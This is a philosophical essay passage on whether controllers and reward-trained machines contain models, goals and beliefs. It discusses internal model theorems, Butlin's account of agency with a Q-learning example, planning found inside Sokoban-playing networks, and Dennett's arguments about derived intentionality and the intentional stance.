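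Although the theorem concerns what a regulator does, not what is inside it, Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. Many people have agreed. Even *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness, accepts that regulation requires internal models and that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

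Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that does cover every good regulator. An observer decides which joint states of the regulator and its surroundings are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is some group of these acceptable states that the pair never leaves once it has entered. The observer can then treat each state of the regulator as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in that group. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator receives new inputs.

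A doorstop qualifies too. It has only one state, so it has only one "belief", which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the doorstop's model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue, at the other extreme. By this measure the adaptive controller's model is less trivial than the doorstop's, because its estimate changes with what the plant does. But the theorem does not show that the beliefs belong to the regulator alone, since another observer could choose different acceptable states and so attribute different beliefs and goals to the regulator.

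### What the internal model principle requires

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more rigorous result in 1976, which control engineers call the internal model principle. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a general version. It concerns a controller that has to deal with signals from some outside source, and it has four assumptions:

- The whole system settles into behaviour that the outside source drives.
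- Regulation becomes perfect, which normally means that the error goes to zero.
- The source affects the controller only through the error, so the controller runs on its own while the error is zero.
- The controller's states over time are enough to distinguish the states of the source.

It follows that, while regulation is perfect, the controller's own changes of state contain a faithful copy of the pattern by which the source changes. An error of zero gives the controller no new information, so it can keep up with the source only if it already contains that pattern.

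The heater that accumulates past error is an example. While the room is at 20 degrees, the accumulated term stays constant, as do the set point and the outdoor temperature. The model in this case is only a quantity that stays the same when there is no error to add to it.

That model fails if the source changes in some other way. If the temperature outside falls by one degree every hour, for example, the room loses an extra 0.1 degrees per hour through its walls with each hour that passes, and the accumulated term has to keep growing at that rate. It grows by 0.2 each hour for each degree of error, so the error must stay at half a degree and the room settles at 19.5. To hold it at 20, an engineer would have to add a second accumulator that feeds the first, because the two together can model something that changes at a steady rate.

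Wonham also states a version in which regulation must stay perfect when the system itself changes. Both error feedback and an internal model are then necessary. If regulation did not have to withstand such changes, an engineer could use a constant that happened to be right. For example, a proportional heater that always supplies an extra 2 degrees per hour holds the room at exactly 20 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside, but at 21 when it is 10 degrees outside.

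The model in the principle is only of how the outside signals change, not of the room, the walls or the heater, although people often take the principle to mean that any competent controller contains a model of its world. The principle also does not apply to controllers that are good but not perfect, such as the plain proportional heater. Wonham describes the principle as capturing only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

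Thobani argues that even a faithful copy need not be a model. When a bicycle rides over bumpy ground, the length of its suspension spring follows the height of the ground under the wheel. If the bumps shrink in a regular pattern, the spring can satisfy all of Wonham's conditions. But the spring follows the ground only because the ground pushes on it, and nothing uses its length to predict what comes next. Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that a system can use to guide its behaviour.

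The heater's accumulated term is a better candidate for a representation than the spring. The heater uses the term, and when the error is zero, the term keeps supplying the heat the room will need if nothing changes. But predicting that nothing will change is about as simple as prediction can be.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The controller with the false formula could succeed at one target but failed when the target changed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something similar for a much wider class of systems. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that each action will move the environment from any one state to any other.

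The environment has a finite number of states. The probability that an action leads from one state to another stays fixed, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which state the environment is in. The agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each goal and history, and it never chooses at random. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

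An outsider can then work out the probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose that an action works 30% of the time and the agent must try it ten times. The agent can aim for either at most r successes or more than r, and its choice of action shows which. When r is 2, the chance of more than 2 successes is 62%, so the best agent aims for that. When r is 3, the chance of at most 3 successes is 65%, so it switches. The outsider can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.3.

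For a true probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.3 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for a perfect agent and about 0.09 for an agent half as successful as the best possible. Competence at longer sequences of subgoals therefore requires a more accurate world model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results needs no such model. To open a door in one move, the agent only needs to know which lever is more likely to work. It would choose the same lever whether the levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so its choice does not reveal the probabilities.

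They tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from records of random moves, and longer records made it competent at deeper goals. It still failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agent became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

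Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, but they prove that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct one. They acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An enormous table could list the right action for every goal and history. The probability of 0.3 could be worked out from its entries, but no part of the table would stand for that probability in the way that the adaptive controller's estimate stands for the multiplier. In practice nobody could build such a table, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. A compact system that chooses equally well probably calculates with something like the probabilities, so the theorem is useful evidence of representation, though not proof.

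*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment. The permitted failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chooses between two options by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

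The extension applies even if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can do as well as possible by making the right first move and then wandering at random, and it may reach its goal without detecting this. The first move still reveals the probabilities, because it has to depend on which option is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes notes that this works only because the goals concern the environment's real states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. An agent could therefore "contain" a world model in this sense without being able to tell where it is in that world.

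None of these results requires the goals to be the agent's own. In the theorem, a goal is an input to the policy, as the target of 10 was an input to the adaptive controller. The agent would pursue the opposite goal just as competently if someone entered that instead.

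## Does learning from reward make a machine an agent?

A machine that learns from reward is not told its goal, unlike the agents in the world-model theorem. It gets only a number after each output and has to discover by trial and error which outputs lead to high numbers. Engineers routinely call such machines "agents", but they would not normally use the word for a spam filter, which learns from correct answers. Butlin argues that this usage marks a real distinction, because a machine can acquire goals by learning from reward but not by learning from correct answers.

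### What AlexNet lacks

AlexNet, an image classifier, meets Dretske's conditions for action but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin attributes this to how it learns. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot produce a label for the sake of what happens later.

Even if AlexNet's labels affected which pictures it saw next, it would not learn to use that influence. If engineers made an easy picture follow every "panda" label, for example, the training method would still compare each label only with the correct answer for the current picture, so AlexNet would never learn to output "panda" in order to get easy pictures.

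DQN, a program that plays Atari games, estimates how many points in total will follow each possible joystick move and picks the move with the highest estimate. In training it never receives the correct estimates, so it has to learn from changes in the score which moves lead to more points later.

Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and learning is part of the reason why they do.
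2. The process behind this is sensitive to instrumental value. It makes use of information about how outputs lead from one input to the next, and it has the function of bringing about more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game.

Neither learning nor useful behaviour alone makes a machine an agent. For example, if a programmer gives a robot an efficient path through a maze, each turn helps it reach the exit, but the robot did not learn to make those turns.

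### A reward two steps away

A small example shows how learning can be sensitive to instrumental value. A system starts in state 1, where it can stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Continuing gives no reward but leads to state 2, where the system can collect a reward of 10, which also ends the episode.

DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state. After every action, it updates that action's value:

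new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best value in the next state − old value)

Here 0.5 is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the value, and 0.9 is the discount, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. If the episode has ended, there is no next state, so that term is zero. All the values start at 0.

On the first pass along the longer route, continuing brings no reward and leads to a state where the best value is still 0, so the value of continuing stays at 0. Collecting the reward of 10 then raises the value of collecting to 5. On the second pass, continuing again brings no reward, but it now leads to a state where the best value is 5, so the value of continuing rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The value of stopping can never exceed 2, so from then on the system assigns continuing the higher value.

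| Pass | Value of continuing | Value of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

With more passes, the values approach 9 and 10. (The system has to choose at random now and then, or it might never make the second pass. One try at stopping gives that action a value of 1, while continuing still has a value of 0.)

Continuing brings no reward itself. With a discount of 0, its value would stay at 0 after any number of passes, and the system would take the 2. Haas illustrates the same point with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee.

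A system can be sensitive to instrumental value without recording where its actions lead. Monte Carlo control runs many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action. Here the averages would be 2 for stopping and 10 for continuing. It doesn't record that state 2 comes in between. Butlin still counts it as sufficient for agency, because where an action leads affects the totals.

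### Functions for parts and goals for wholes

On a selected-effects theory that covers learning, a connection in AlexNet has the function of helping to produce correct labels, because training preserved it for doing so. Connections in DQN have functions for the same reason. But DQN's history also explains its outputs in a way that AlexNet's does not. The system in the example continues because continuing has led to more reward over whole episodes. The whole system goes through an episode, so the standard of success set by this history applies to the whole system. Butlin calls that standard a goal.

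AlexNet can also be judged by an overall standard, the number of pictures it labels correctly, but that number is only the sum of separate successes. AlexNet cannot raise it by accepting an error now in return for better results later, so the whole system has nothing to achieve beyond what it achieves with each picture.

Butlin does not mean this thin notion of a goal to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents also need some unity of purpose. People who want both food and their friends' respect have to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or they will undo with one action what they achieved with another. A single reward makes this easy for a system like DQN, because every outcome counts on the same scale. DQN also has very little to reconcile, because engineers train it separately on each game and it loses the ability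 to play one game when it learns another.

### Slot machines and ready-made maps

According to Butlin, systems that learn from reward in bandit problems are generally not agents. In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses between several options and has to find out which gives the most reward. Its choices never change the situation it faces, so it can't act now to reach a particular situation later. The adaptive controller that estimates a plant's multiplier doesn't qualify as an agent for a similar reason. Its outputs affect what it measures next, but it chooses each one only to hit the target at that step.

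The verdict on bandits is open to doubt. Suppose lever A always pays 5, while lever B pays either 8 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. Ten pulls of A earn 50. A system that tries B first and then uses the better lever earns 80 if B is good and 45 if it is bad, an average of 62.5. The first pull of B pays only 4 on average, less than A, so the reason to make it is to find out which kind of lever B is. That looks like instrumental behaviour, even though the pull doesn't change the levers.

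Butlin could answer that the system did not learn that experimenting is worthwhile, because its designer wrote the rule for when to try a new lever. A Q-learner, by contrast, learns that continuing is worthwhile. This answer is good, but it makes agency depend on what the system has learned instead of on whether the environment changes. It also suggests that the boundary is gradual. A forum post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, treats instrumentality as a scale, with systems that need thousands of unrewarded steps at one end and systems that get a grade for each output at the other.

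Planning is a harder case. If a programmer gives a system a complete map of the two-state example, including the rewards, the system can calculate that continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and choose correctly the first time. Butlin denies that such a planner is an agent, because it has learned nothing and so has little autonomy. But Butlin counts a system called R-Max as an agent. R-Max explores first, records where each action leads and how much reward each state gives, and then does the same kind of calculation. On Butlin's view, two machines could therefore have the same map and do the same calculation, but only the one that learned its map would be an agent.

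There is some reason to exclude planners. If the map is wrong and state 2 gives no reward, the planner will keep making the same mistake, whereas R-Max can learn that the map is wrong. But a programmer may supply the rules of a hard puzzle without knowing how to solve it, leaving the planner to work out the solution. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on Butlin's later work, reports a criterion that excludes behaviour only when it comes wholly from the designers' knowledge. The planner's moves in the puzzle do not come wholly from that knowledge, so excluding all planners seems too strict.

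### When training stops

Engineers often train a system on reward until it plays a game well, then freeze its parameters. Butlin considers two views of the frozen system. On the first, agents are things that can learn to behave instrumentally, so the system was already an agent before training and stopped being one when the engineers froze it. On the second, agents are things that perform actions, and an action is an output with the right kind of history. The system therefore gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of its outputs, and it remains one after training. Butlin prefers the second view.

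*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) discusses a test that seems to favour the other view, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions had different effects. Suppose the values in the example have settled at 9 and 10, and the reward in state 2 drops from 10 to 1. If the system is still learning, six more passes along the longer route lower the value of continuing to about 1.8, and it switches to stopping. A frozen system keeps taking the longer route indefinitely, for a reward of 1 each time.

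A network whose weights are frozen can no longer learn, but that looks more like a limitation of an agent than the absence of one. Someone who can no longer form new memories might keep walking to a shop that has closed down, and each walk would still be an action with a goal. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also connect agents' abilities with a history of practice and feedback, which reward-trained systems have and systems that follow programmed logical rules lack. They point out that the abilities of people and dogs fade without practice. A frozen network's abilities do not fade, but it is hard to see why using an ability would count as an action only if the ability could fade.

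### An imitator that never saw the score

If history matters this much, two machines that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents. Suppose engineers record which move a trained DQN makes on a huge number of screens, then use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin holds that only DQN is an agent, even if the two networks play identically.

In the two-state example, the imitator would learn only that the correct answer is "continue" in state 1 and "collect" in state 2. It would never receive a 2 or a 10. It would have learned "stop" for state 1 just as readily if its teachers had given that answer.

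The reward still explains the imitator's behaviour indirectly. The imitator continues because its training examples contained "continue", and they contained it because DQN had learned that continuing led to a reward of 10. Butlin accepts this but thinks it is not enough to make the imitator an agent, because the imitator's own learning did not depend on where its outputs would lead.

A copy of DQN is a problem for this reply because, like the copied classifier, it hasn't learned anything itself. If the copy is an agent because its parameters came from a process that was sensitive to reward, then the imitator's parameters also came from such a process, though less directly. Butlin's conditions do not specify where the process begins. The copy preserves what learning from reward produced, whereas a different kind of learning had to build the imitator from scratch, but this seems a small difference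 for agency to depend on.

A network can also learn by imitation how to learn from reward. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network learns to predict records of another system's whole course of learning, including its early failures. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, notes that the resulting network can link rewards with earlier observations and actions, which affects what it does next.

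*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports a later criterion of Butlin's that seems to fit this case better. A system meets it if it can produce outputs explained by its own sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning roughly that it changes in response to information about its goals and so gets better at reaching them over several steps. An imitator of DQN's finished play fails this test, but a network that has acquired the ability to learn from reward could pass, whatever training gave it that ability.

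### Does looking ahead amount to having a reason?

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) makes a stronger claim about some reward-trained systems. It argues that those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". As Dung explains the argument, such a system represents what would follow from each action and how valuable the results would be, and uses this information to choose. It therefore acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

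In this example, forward search lets a system adapt sooner when a reward changes. When the reward in state 2 drops from 10 to 1, a Q-learner needs six more passes before it changes its behaviour. A system that searches forward only has to correct one entry in its model. It then calculates that continuing is worth 0.9, which is less than the 2 it gets for stopping, so it stops. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals.

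Dung accepts the distinction but denies that it amounts to acting for reasons. Parts of the human brain calculate the outcomes of possible movements in ways that a person cannot experience or reflect on, and we would not normally call the results the person's reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or reject them, would be enough. Some current or near-future model-based systems might have the beliefs, but they would also need to be able to reflect on their reasons.

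This dispute is partly about the word "reason". A forward searcher responds to a fact about where its action leads, whereas a Q-learner only looks up a stored value. But neither evaluates whether the fact is a good reason. In Dung's profile, forward search counts as a higher grade of goal-directedness, and a learned sensitivity to instrumental value is the lowest grade of planning, which a game-playing system like DQN reaches. DQN also runs without prompting and learns about its environment, though it affects only a virtual world.

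In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes that agency has a single essential property rather than a profile of properties. An agent must be able to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. This would change several of Butlin's verdicts. A planner with a ready-made map can model what would happen if it acted differently, so it would seem to be an agent even though it has learned nothing. Whether DQN is an agent depends on what counts as a model. It estimates the score to expect from moves it does not make, which is counterfactual information of a sort, but a bandit system has such estimates for its levers too. If a model must include what would happen, and not just how much reward would follow, we need to know what DQN has learned beyond its estimates.

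### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

The game Sokoban is useful for testing whether learning from reward makes a machine an agent. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. "Model-free" means the network's designers gave it no model of the game and no separate procedure for searching ahead.

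The researchers first tested whether the network's activity contained a plan. For each square of the board, they used a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activity there whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted whether the player would later move onto the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate.

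A plan that researchers can detect in a network might still not affect its moves, so they also altered the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 to test the player's path and 200 to test a box's path. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then changed its activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point it towards the start of the long one. When they changed the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of tests of the player's path and 80.6% of tests of the box's path. Random changes of about the same size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random changes.

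Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their experiments give strong evidence that the network's plans influence its actions. The evidence that it evaluates those plans consists mostly of examples in which it appears to start on an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to another.

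Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe some of the missing mechanism in a similar network. They sorted its 96 internal channels by hand and found 59 that carry planned paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's puzzle-solving rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

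They also worked out how the network builds a path. Some of its connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, by activating the square that a push would lead to. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and removes it, leaving room for another. These connections represent where actions lead, which is part of what R-Max stores explicitly. The researchers found the same type of connection in four other networks they had trained separately.

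An earlier study of this kind of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues 2024), found behaviour that fits Butlin's notion of instrumental value especially well. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moves in circles. These moves don't affect the boxes, but they give the network more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training rewards this.

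The evidence from Crafter, a more varied game, is less direct. The player gathers materials, makes tools and has to stay alive. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes changing one thing at a time in a game state and recording how a trained system's prediction of future reward changed. The predictions reflected what the player needs for particular achievements, what raises or lowers health, and the limited amount of reward in the world. However, in this training method, the part that predicts reward only helps to train the part that chooses moves, so the experiment shows that the system has learned these facts but not that it acts on them.

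These results matter to the argument about history. Butlin rejected theories that define action by the reasoning that immediately precedes it, partly because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before producing an output. The Sokoban network does, so a theory of that kind could at least separate it from AlexNet. Such a theory could also classify some imitators differently. A network that learned to copy the Sokoban player's moves, and in doing so came to build and discard paths in the same way, would be choosing pushes because they lead to targets, even though it had never received a reward.

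### Is the reward only the designer's goal?

Even if the Sokoban network plans, someone else decided that putting boxes on targets would earn points, so perhaps the machine serves its designer's purpose as a clock serves its owner's. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that reinforcement learning typically gets its values from outside, whereas strong autonomy requires a system to set and revise its own goals. Haas similarly describes the reward as the researcher's way of telling the machine what to achieve.

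Most animals would probably fail a requirement to set their own goals. No animal chose to find sugar rewarding. Haas discusses the puzzle of where an animal's rewards come from, since nothing in nature gives it a score. One suggestion is that evolved mechanisms turn sensations such as the taste of an apple into reward. Breeders who wanted their sheep herded bred sheepdogs to enjoy herding, yet when a sheepdog runs after a stray sheep, we don't conclude that the goal is only the breeder's. This example is a reply to the objection that evolution, unlike a designer, has no goals to pass on.

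It is also unclear what "outside" means. Haas notes that reinforcement learning treats everything the learner cannot change at will as its environment, sometimes including parts of its own body. By that definition, an animal's reward might come from outside too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a chosen frame of reference. If they are right, an engineer could equally well draw the system's boundary around both the network and the program that calculates its score, and the reward would then come from inside.

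The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini propose a test for when a thing cannot have mental states of its own. As *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports it, a thing fails the test if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppet fails because a puppeteer's intentions explain each of its movements. DQN passes, since nobody had any view about which way it should push the joystick on a particular screen. But a pocket calculator may pass too, because nobody needs to have thought about the sum it is doing. The test therefore removes one objection to the claim that DQN is an agent, but does not show that the claim is true.

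A network can also learn something different from the reward its designers chose. In the game Sokoban, each step loses the network 0.1 points, so a longer path should have a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of activity along a planned path did not reflect this penalty. The network tends to take short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The reward had shaped the network without giving it a copy of the designers' scoring rule. Butlin points out that in this kind of training, the reward changes a network's connections only after it has produced an output, and the network does not receive the reward as an input.

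A harder problem for Butlin's theory is that its second condition refers to the function of the learning process, and in a machine that function comes from the designers. Suppose an engineer mistakenly types a minus sign in front of the reward. The program now strengthens whatever leads to low scores, and after a month of training it loses every game as quickly as possible. If the machine's goal depends on the function the engineer intended, the goal is a high score and the machine fails completely. If it depends on what the learning process actually promotes, the goal is to lose and the machine is very good at it. The second answer gives the machine a goal that no person had, but it also means that nothing has gone wrong by the machine's own standard, the same difficulty that arose for the heater with the inaccurate sensor.

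## Is human meaning any less derived than a machine's?

People who say that a trained machine only borrows its goals and meanings from its designers usually assume that humans don't borrow theirs from anyone. Dennett rejects that assumption in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. The paper grew out of a conversation with Fodor about how a state can misrepresent something. Dennett suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless disc) as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because John Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality.

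### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's machine sells soft drinks in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, its coin tester enters a state he calls Q, which means roughly "this is a genuine US quarter". Certain slugs also put it into Q. Nothing inside the machine makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. We call the slug cases mistakes because the machine's makers and owners want quarters.

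Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so both coins put the machine into the same physical state. In Panama, however, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is a slug. The state therefore has a different meaning there, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett agrees with Millikan that the reason the machine is in Panama determines when its acceptances start to mean "quarter-balboa". If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the machine correctly identifies the first one it accepts, even if its counter still includes ten years of American coins. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody sees that the machine is useful and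 puts it to work.

Fodor and Searle could accept all this, since they think talk of a vending machine's mistakes is only a manner of speaking. They disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose Jones, who has often seen horses, travels to a planet that has schmorses instead, a different species that only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell from horses. When Jones first sees a schmorse, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Many people feel there must be a fact about which thought he has. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the vending machine.

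### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett supports this with a story about a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. A capsule at a fixed site could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger.

Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, so yours must be able to compete for fuel and judge when an alliance is worthwhile. It also needs to monitor its internal states, and will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

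If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, this robot does not really plan or decide anything. But Dennett points out that the story closely resembles the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot look after themselves, and natural selection has built bodies that preserve them. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The vending machine's states have only derived meaning, because what they mean depends on what people select the machine to do.
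2. The robot's states also have only derived meaning, however sophisticated it is, because somebody built it to serve a purpose.
3. Natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes in much the same way as an engineer builds the robot to preserve the sleeper.
4. If being built in this way makes the robot's meaning derived, it makes human meaning derived too.
5. So human meaning is derived.

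Dennett takes premise 2 from his opponents, and a reader who accepts premises 3 and 4 could argue in the opposite direction. If human beings have original intentionality even though natural selection built them for a purpose, then being built for a purpose does not rule it out, and the robot may have it too. Both arguments put human beings and the robot in the same position, which is the part of the conclusion that matters most for machines.

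Dennett admits that it is awkward to derive human meaning from genes, which have intentions only metaphorically. He answers that natural selection favours things for reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood, without representing those reasons. He concludes that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which is a source of meaning even though it has no thoughts.

### What follows for human thoughts

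Dennett accepts the consequence that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean. The meaning of the vending machine's state changed without any internal change. In principle, a thought's meaning could change in the same way, and looking inward would not reveal the difference. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on its designer's intentions. But he sympathised with the reply that it would be bizarre if people did not know directly what they mean by "plus".

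This consequence is less alarming than it sounds. If Jones says "I'm thinking about a horse", he is right, because "horse" means the same in his report as in his thought. He just cannot tell by introspection whether the word covers horses, schmorses or both.

The other consequence is that when two interpretations fit equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. Dennett imagines a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met was methane, but when a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that glug as well. If the word means methane, they are wrong, and if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon, they are right. Nothing they have done or would do favours either meaning, so Dennett thinks there is nothing left to find out. Chemistry lessons would make them choose one meaning without revealing which they had in mind before.

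Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that there is no hidden fact in such cases, but does not see why Dennett infers that meaning is indeterminate because it is derived. The inference looks doubtful. A road sign's meaning is entirely derived, yet it is precise because a road authority wrote it down. The meaning of "glug" is vague because of how the tribe uses the word, and it would be vague whether or not natural selection had designed the tribe.

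Dennett could answer that a designer's intention does not permanently fix a thing's function. Someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce one that is useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight. Still, as long as drivers use the deer sign as the authority intended, its meaning is clear, so derived meaning can be more definite than underived meaning.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

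If no deeper fact lies behind our interpretations, we need to know when it is right to interpret something as having beliefs. Dennett's answer is his theory of the intentional stance. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) describes this stance as one of three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. On the physical stance, we work from its physical state and the laws of nature. On the design stance, we assume that its parts have functions and are working properly, as when we predict that a radio will get louder if someone turns up the volume. On the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and use its situation and purpose to work out what it ought to believe and want.

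The choice between the stances is practical. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits would take far too long, but we may do quite well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires.

Dennett allows us to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. As Bennett describes it, we would then say that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought closing the switch would warm it.

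John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held a similar view. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy 1979) argues that we can legitimately say a machine has a belief when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and that saying so is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. In Searle's account, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, and just right.

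McCarthy was claiming very little, though Searle told the story as an example of an exaggerated claim. On McCarthy's view, the thermostat has no opinion about anything else, not even about whether the heating is on. It does not need to understand what cold is, because "too cold" is part of our description of it. McCarthy chose thermostats because they are simple enough to show clearly what ascribing beliefs involves. He thought such ascription was most useful for things whose structure we know very little about. Even when a program's full text is available, a programmer may find a fault faster by asking what the program wrongly believes than by reading every line.

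McCarthy's rule is to prefer the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what a thing does. Under this rule, a stone does not believe that it is in the right place and should stay there, because it does nothing that such a belief is needed to explain. The rule does not clearly exclude ascribing beliefs to a marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl.

Bennett's "unity condition" does exclude the marble. Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if this unites episodes that have nothing else in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and moves them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we have no reason to mention beliefs. Another animal gets its food by running, climbing or swimming, in response to various smells and sounds. No single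 mechanism covers all and only those episodes. In each of them, the animal does what it thinks will bring it food, so we expect it to dig if its food is underground.

By this test the thermostat has no beliefs, because the same mechanism closes the switch every time. McCarthy partly answered this by noting that thermostats measure temperature in different ways, yet "it believes that the room is too cold" applies to all of them. However, that description groups many thermostats together, whereas Bennett's condition concerns the different things that one animal does.

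Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that Bennett's condition does not draw a sharp line, since what one theorist sees as a unifying concept may be another's shorthand for a list of reflexes. He thinks all real systems, including people, only approximate the ideal of responding to reasons, as real bearings only approximate a frictionless one. Bennett also thinks responding to reasons is a matter of degree, but he thinks some things are too simple to be on the scale at all. They need not disagree about the robot in Dennett's story, which easily meets Bennett's condition because it looks for energy in many different ways.

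### Mistakes that do not depend on an owner

Bennett also uses the variety of an animal's behaviour to explain how the animal can be wrong. Suppose an animal snaps up flies, and occasionally a bit of bark that the wind blows past. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. To choose between these, Dennett would ask what natural selection favoured the behaviour for, whereas Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies and the bark was a mistake. People attributed beliefs to animals for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection, which suggests that they did not need to know about natural selection to do so.

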